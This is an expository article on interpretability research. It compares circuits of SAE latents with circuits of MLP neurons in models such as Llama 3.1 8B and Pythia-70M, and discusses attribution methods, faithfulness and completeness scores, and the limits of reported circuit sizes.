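In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues warned that tracing features through the many neurons they combine could produce intractably large circuits. In an influential comparison from the same year, circuits made of SAE latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons, which seemed to support the warning. However, that comparison used neurons in the broad sense, and most of the difference disappears when the neurons are MLP hidden units.

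### Scoring a circuit

The standard test uses pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural.

| Task | Sentence and correct verb | Altered sentence and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
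| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The measure of performance, m, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect form. For "The secretaries near the cars", m is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

1. For each unit, they estimate how much m would change if the unit's activation came from the altered sentence. This estimate is the unit's attribution score.
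2. They keep the k units with the largest scores.
3. They replace every other unit's activation with its average over the dataset, and run the model on new sentences.
4. They repeat this for different values of k.

If C is the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every unit at its average, the two scores are

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

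Suppose m averages 3.0 in the whole model, 0.2 when every unit is set to its average, and 2.7 when only the circuit runs normally. Faithfulness is then (2.7 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.89. If m is 0.4 when everything except the circuit runs normally, completeness is (0.4 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or 0.07. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Measuring only faithfulness would miss duplicated mechanisms. If either of two neurons can indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, a circuit with only one of them could have faithfulness near 1. But the model would still get the verb right without that circuit, so its completeness would also be near 1.

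A reported circuit size is an upper limit on how many units the behaviour needs, for two reasons. A unit counts separately at each token position, so a circuit of 200 neurons may include the same neuron several times. The ranking also scores units one at a time, so the top k may not be the smallest set that works.

### SAE latents against coordinates

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues compared circuits of SAE nodes with circuits of neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. Circuits with fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few SAE nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

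In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any direction along a stored axis, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". They found the neuron circuits by running the same procedure with neurons in place of SAE latents, so these neurons are coordinates of the same three vectors. None of the three comes out of an elementwise nonlinearity, so the comparison includes no neurons under the narrow definition.

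The node counts also understate the size of the SAE circuits. The SAEs' reconstructions left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. Marks and colleagues allowed circuits to include the remainder as an error node, which counts as one node although it is a whole vector. They acknowledge that such a node is not fairly comparable with a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' maximum performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

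Small circuits can also leave out much of a behaviour. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit that people could annotate. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

They also tested whether the units were useful for editing a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession 61.9% of the time. They then examined the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. They gave up on doing this with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced set to choose 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

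This is good evidence that SAE latents can be more useful than coordinates of a layer's output or the residual stream, but it doesn't show how MLP hidden units would have compared.

### From MLP outputs to MLP activations

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four tasks, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it. They compared the coordinates of the MLP activations, the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. They also tested SAEs for the last three, with eight latents for each coordinate.

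The first experiments kept Marks and colleagues' attribution method, integrated gradients, and changed only the unit. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Switching to activations therefore closed most of the gap in size with SAE circuits, which were still somewhat smaller.

MLP activations and MLP outputs can be compared unusually directly because the output is a linear function of the activations. Setting every activation to its average therefore also sets every output coordinate to its average, so the model with no units kept is the same in both cases. The model with all units kept is also the same, so the two kinds of circuit differ only in how quickly performance recovers as more units are kept.

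A simple calculation suggests why the difference is so large. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden unit's output vector has 4,096 entries. Suppose these entries follow a bell curve and a later layer reads exactly the direction that the unit writes. Preserving half of the unit's effect then takes about 500 output coordinates, while keeping the hidden unit itself preserves all of it. The ratio for a whole circuit need not be 500 to 1, because several hidden units can share the same output coordinates.

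The number of candidates also differs. Each layer has 14,336 hidden units but 4,096 output coordinates, and an SAE with eight latents per coordinate has 32,768. As in Kearney's comparison, the larger set has an advantage, but 3.5 times as many candidates seems unlikely to explain circuits 100 times smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that the number of latents did not significantly affect circuit size. A random rotation of the MLP activations would be a better test, because it would change the axes but not the number of candidates.

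The highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden units were spread more evenly through the model. A circuit of output coordinates may therefore reveal more about how the model produces the verb than about how it identifies the subject.

The result also held in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs in the 2B model, and much smaller ones in the 9B model. In both, MLP activations came close to the SAEs.

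### From integrated gradients to RelP

Arora and colleagues then changed the attribution method. Computing each unit's true effect would require running the model once per unit, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to an activation by the difference between the activation's values on the two sentences. This estimate can be very inaccurate when the gradient changes between those values.

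Suppose m rises one for one with a unit's activation, but only above 1, and the activation is 0 on the altered sentence and 2 on the original. The true effect is 1. The simple estimate multiplies the change in activation, 2, by the gradient on the original sentence, 1, which gives 2. Using the gradient on the altered sentence, which is 0, gives an estimate of 0.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from one value to the other:

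IG = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

where v is the activation on the original sentence and v′ the activation on the altered one. In the example, the average gradient is 0.5, which gives the correct effect of 1. But the method needs several passes through the model (ten in these experiments), and earlier work had found it noisy in deep networks.

RelP, which Farnoush Jafari and coauthors published in 2025 and Arora and colleagues developed concurrently, takes one backward pass. For each sentence, it treats certain quantities as constants: the attention weights, the number by which RMSNorm divides a vector, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. SiLU turns 2 into 1.76, so its factor is 0.88. Multiplying 2 by SiLU's true gradient at that point (1.09) would give 2.18, while multiplying it by the constant factor gives exactly 1.76. Because RelP also halves gradients at multiplications,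 the attribution scores are conserved from layer to layer. The score for the agreement test is then

RelP = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v in the simplified model

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, matching the SAEs. RelP also improved circuits built from MLP output coordinates and residual coordinates. It slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs, but not those built from SAEs on the residual stream.

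Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only to choose units, and they test the resulting circuits on the original model. A poor approximation would therefore produce a worse circuit rather than a falsely good score. The smaller circuits show that integrated gradients had been including neurons the task didn't need. A better search might also find smaller SAE circuits, so the similar sizes of neuron and SAE circuits depend on the methods available. The 100-fold difference between the two MLP vectors appeared before the method changed.

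Matching sentence pairs are hard to construct for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test with the original sentences alone, measuring each activation's distance from zero instead of from its value on an altered sentence. MLP activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

### What a count of 200 neurons leaves out

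A circuit of MLP activations has no attention units. The researchers don't ablate the attention layers, so these run normally throughout the test. More exactly, 200 neurons are enough when the model keeps all its attention heads. Leaving attention intact is a reasonable way to compare MLP activations with MLP outputs, but it makes the count hard to compare with Marks and colleagues' circuits, whose nodes include attention outputs and the residual stream.

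There are many more connections, or edges, than neurons. To rank the edges, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. By comparison, the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings in a weight-sparse model had 9 edges.

Two circuits of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to understand. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase. Some of its neurons had clear roles, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages and one in layer 29 that is active before forms of the verb "be". But the automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues often missed these roles. One neuron in layer 19 responds to plural subjects with negative activations, while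 its automatic description mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". The agreement test does not measure whether SAE latents would be easier to label than these neurons.

The tasks are also narrow. All four concern one grammatical distinction in short sentences built from templates, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the sentences used to choose the circuit. A behaviour that involves many facts or a long text could need far more neurons.

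### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced more complex behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The task comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and coauthors at Anthropic. A model can answer by connecting Dallas with Texas and then Texas with Austin.

They added up the model's five highest logits and kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of that total. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and coauthors found using learned units in a different model.

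To test the labels, they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as the group's label suggested. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but not that of Texas.

A single neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, had a similar effect across the dataset. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. This is strong evidence that one MLP neuron can have a consistent role in this task.

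The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and left out the other 234. They also chose the multiplier for each group. The steering tests show that the groups affect the answer in the expected way, but not that those 23 neurons are enough to produce it.

Before tracing, they also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. These neurons appeared so often partly because activations were measured from zero. A neuron whose activation is always near 5 can then get a high score on every question, even though it does not distinguish between questions. If activations were compared between paired sentences instead, its score would be close to zero. Excluding such neurons makes a circuit easier to read, but the model may still need their constant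 contribution.

An arithmetic task gave cleaner evidence, because the right label for every problem is known in advance. Arora and colleagues had the model solve all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random problem with a given last digit has a higher attribution score than a random problem without it, so 0.5 means no relationship. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999.

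A search over so many neurons could turn up high values by luck. To check for this, the researchers also looked for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder when divided by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

*ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, tries to make such circuits easier to read. Their method groups related neurons into supernodes and describes each one by the parts of the input that drive it and by its contribution to the output. A language model then summarises the descriptions. The researchers apply the method to the capitals questions and to harmful medical advice, and repeat the analyses on Qwen3 32B. In the paper on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues say this work addresses the problem of circuit size "to a great extent", but they are assessing their own work, and *ADAG* is not an independent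 replication of the 200-neuron result.

### Choosing neurons by activation

Anthropic's method for tracing circuits uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared these units with neurons in an 18-layer language model and found the transcoder units much better on every measure of interpretability and reconstruction. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison selected neurons only by the size of their activations and never ran them through the same tracing procedure.

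The objection is mostly right. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a chosen activation threshold to zero and used only the remaining neurons in their comparisons. But besides measuring reconstruction, they built attribution graphs from those neurons and compared them with graphs built from transcoders. Arora and colleagues want a comparison that starts with all the neurons and removes neurons according to their effect on the output.

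The difference matters because a large activation can have a small effect. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation raises the correct logit by 0.1. Another has an activation of 0.5, and each unit raises the logit by 4. The first adds 0.3 to the logit and the second adds 2, but an activation threshold of 1 keeps only the first. In a gated MLP, the same rule would also delete every negative activation, however large its magnitude. In Ameisen and colleagues' own tests on transcoder units, influence through the graph predicted the effect of ablating a unit significantly better than the size of its activation did.

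They used a threshold because running the model with all its neurons reproduces its output exactly but leaves far too many active units to inspect. They chose one at which the neurons were about as interpretable, according to automated scores, as the units of their smallest transcoders. The comparison shows that highly active neurons alone reproduce the model poorly, but it provides little evidence about circuits of neurons ranked by attribution.

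Cross-layer transcoders can also make a graph much easier to read by combining units that repeat across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder for each layer gave a path through seven units that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced them to units in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can hide steps the model takes. In their example, units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. They also say that researchers could use MLP neurons in the rest of their method and "still produce useful insights".

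### Finding a known variable

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) report in *MIB* that SAE features are no better than neurons, using "neurons" in the broad sense of "non-featurized hidden vectors". Arora and colleagues reached a similar-sounding conclusion, but about different units and a different task.

The benchmark has two parts. One is about which components of a model, and which connections between them, matter for a task. The other is about where a model represents a variable that the researchers have already named, and the finding about SAEs comes from this part.

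Suppose the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers run the model on one question whose second option is correct and another whose fourth option is correct. They rewrite a hidden vector from each run as features, which may be SAE latents, directions learned from examples, or the vector's coordinates. They copy the features thought to represent position from the second run into the first. If the model now picks the fourth option on the first question, those features probably represent the position.

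The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn which directions to copy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods trained with nonlinear functions later improved results substantially.

The score in this part depends on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, so a method that copies 300 coordinates could do as well as one that copies a single latent. In the agreement test, the 300 coordinates would count as a circuit 300 times as large as the single latent. SAE latents could therefore give much smaller circuits than residual coordinates and still be no better for finding a known variable. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues' result neither supports nor contradicts the claim about MLP activations.

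The other part of the benchmark is closer to the agreement test, and it provides a check on RelP. One of its scores is

CMD = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, and k runs from 0 to 1. A lower score is better. Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.08 for RelP on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random ranking. They call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, but a simpler method that uses a single gradient also averaged 0.08. These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the tie does not show that the simpler method would do as well on individual neurons.
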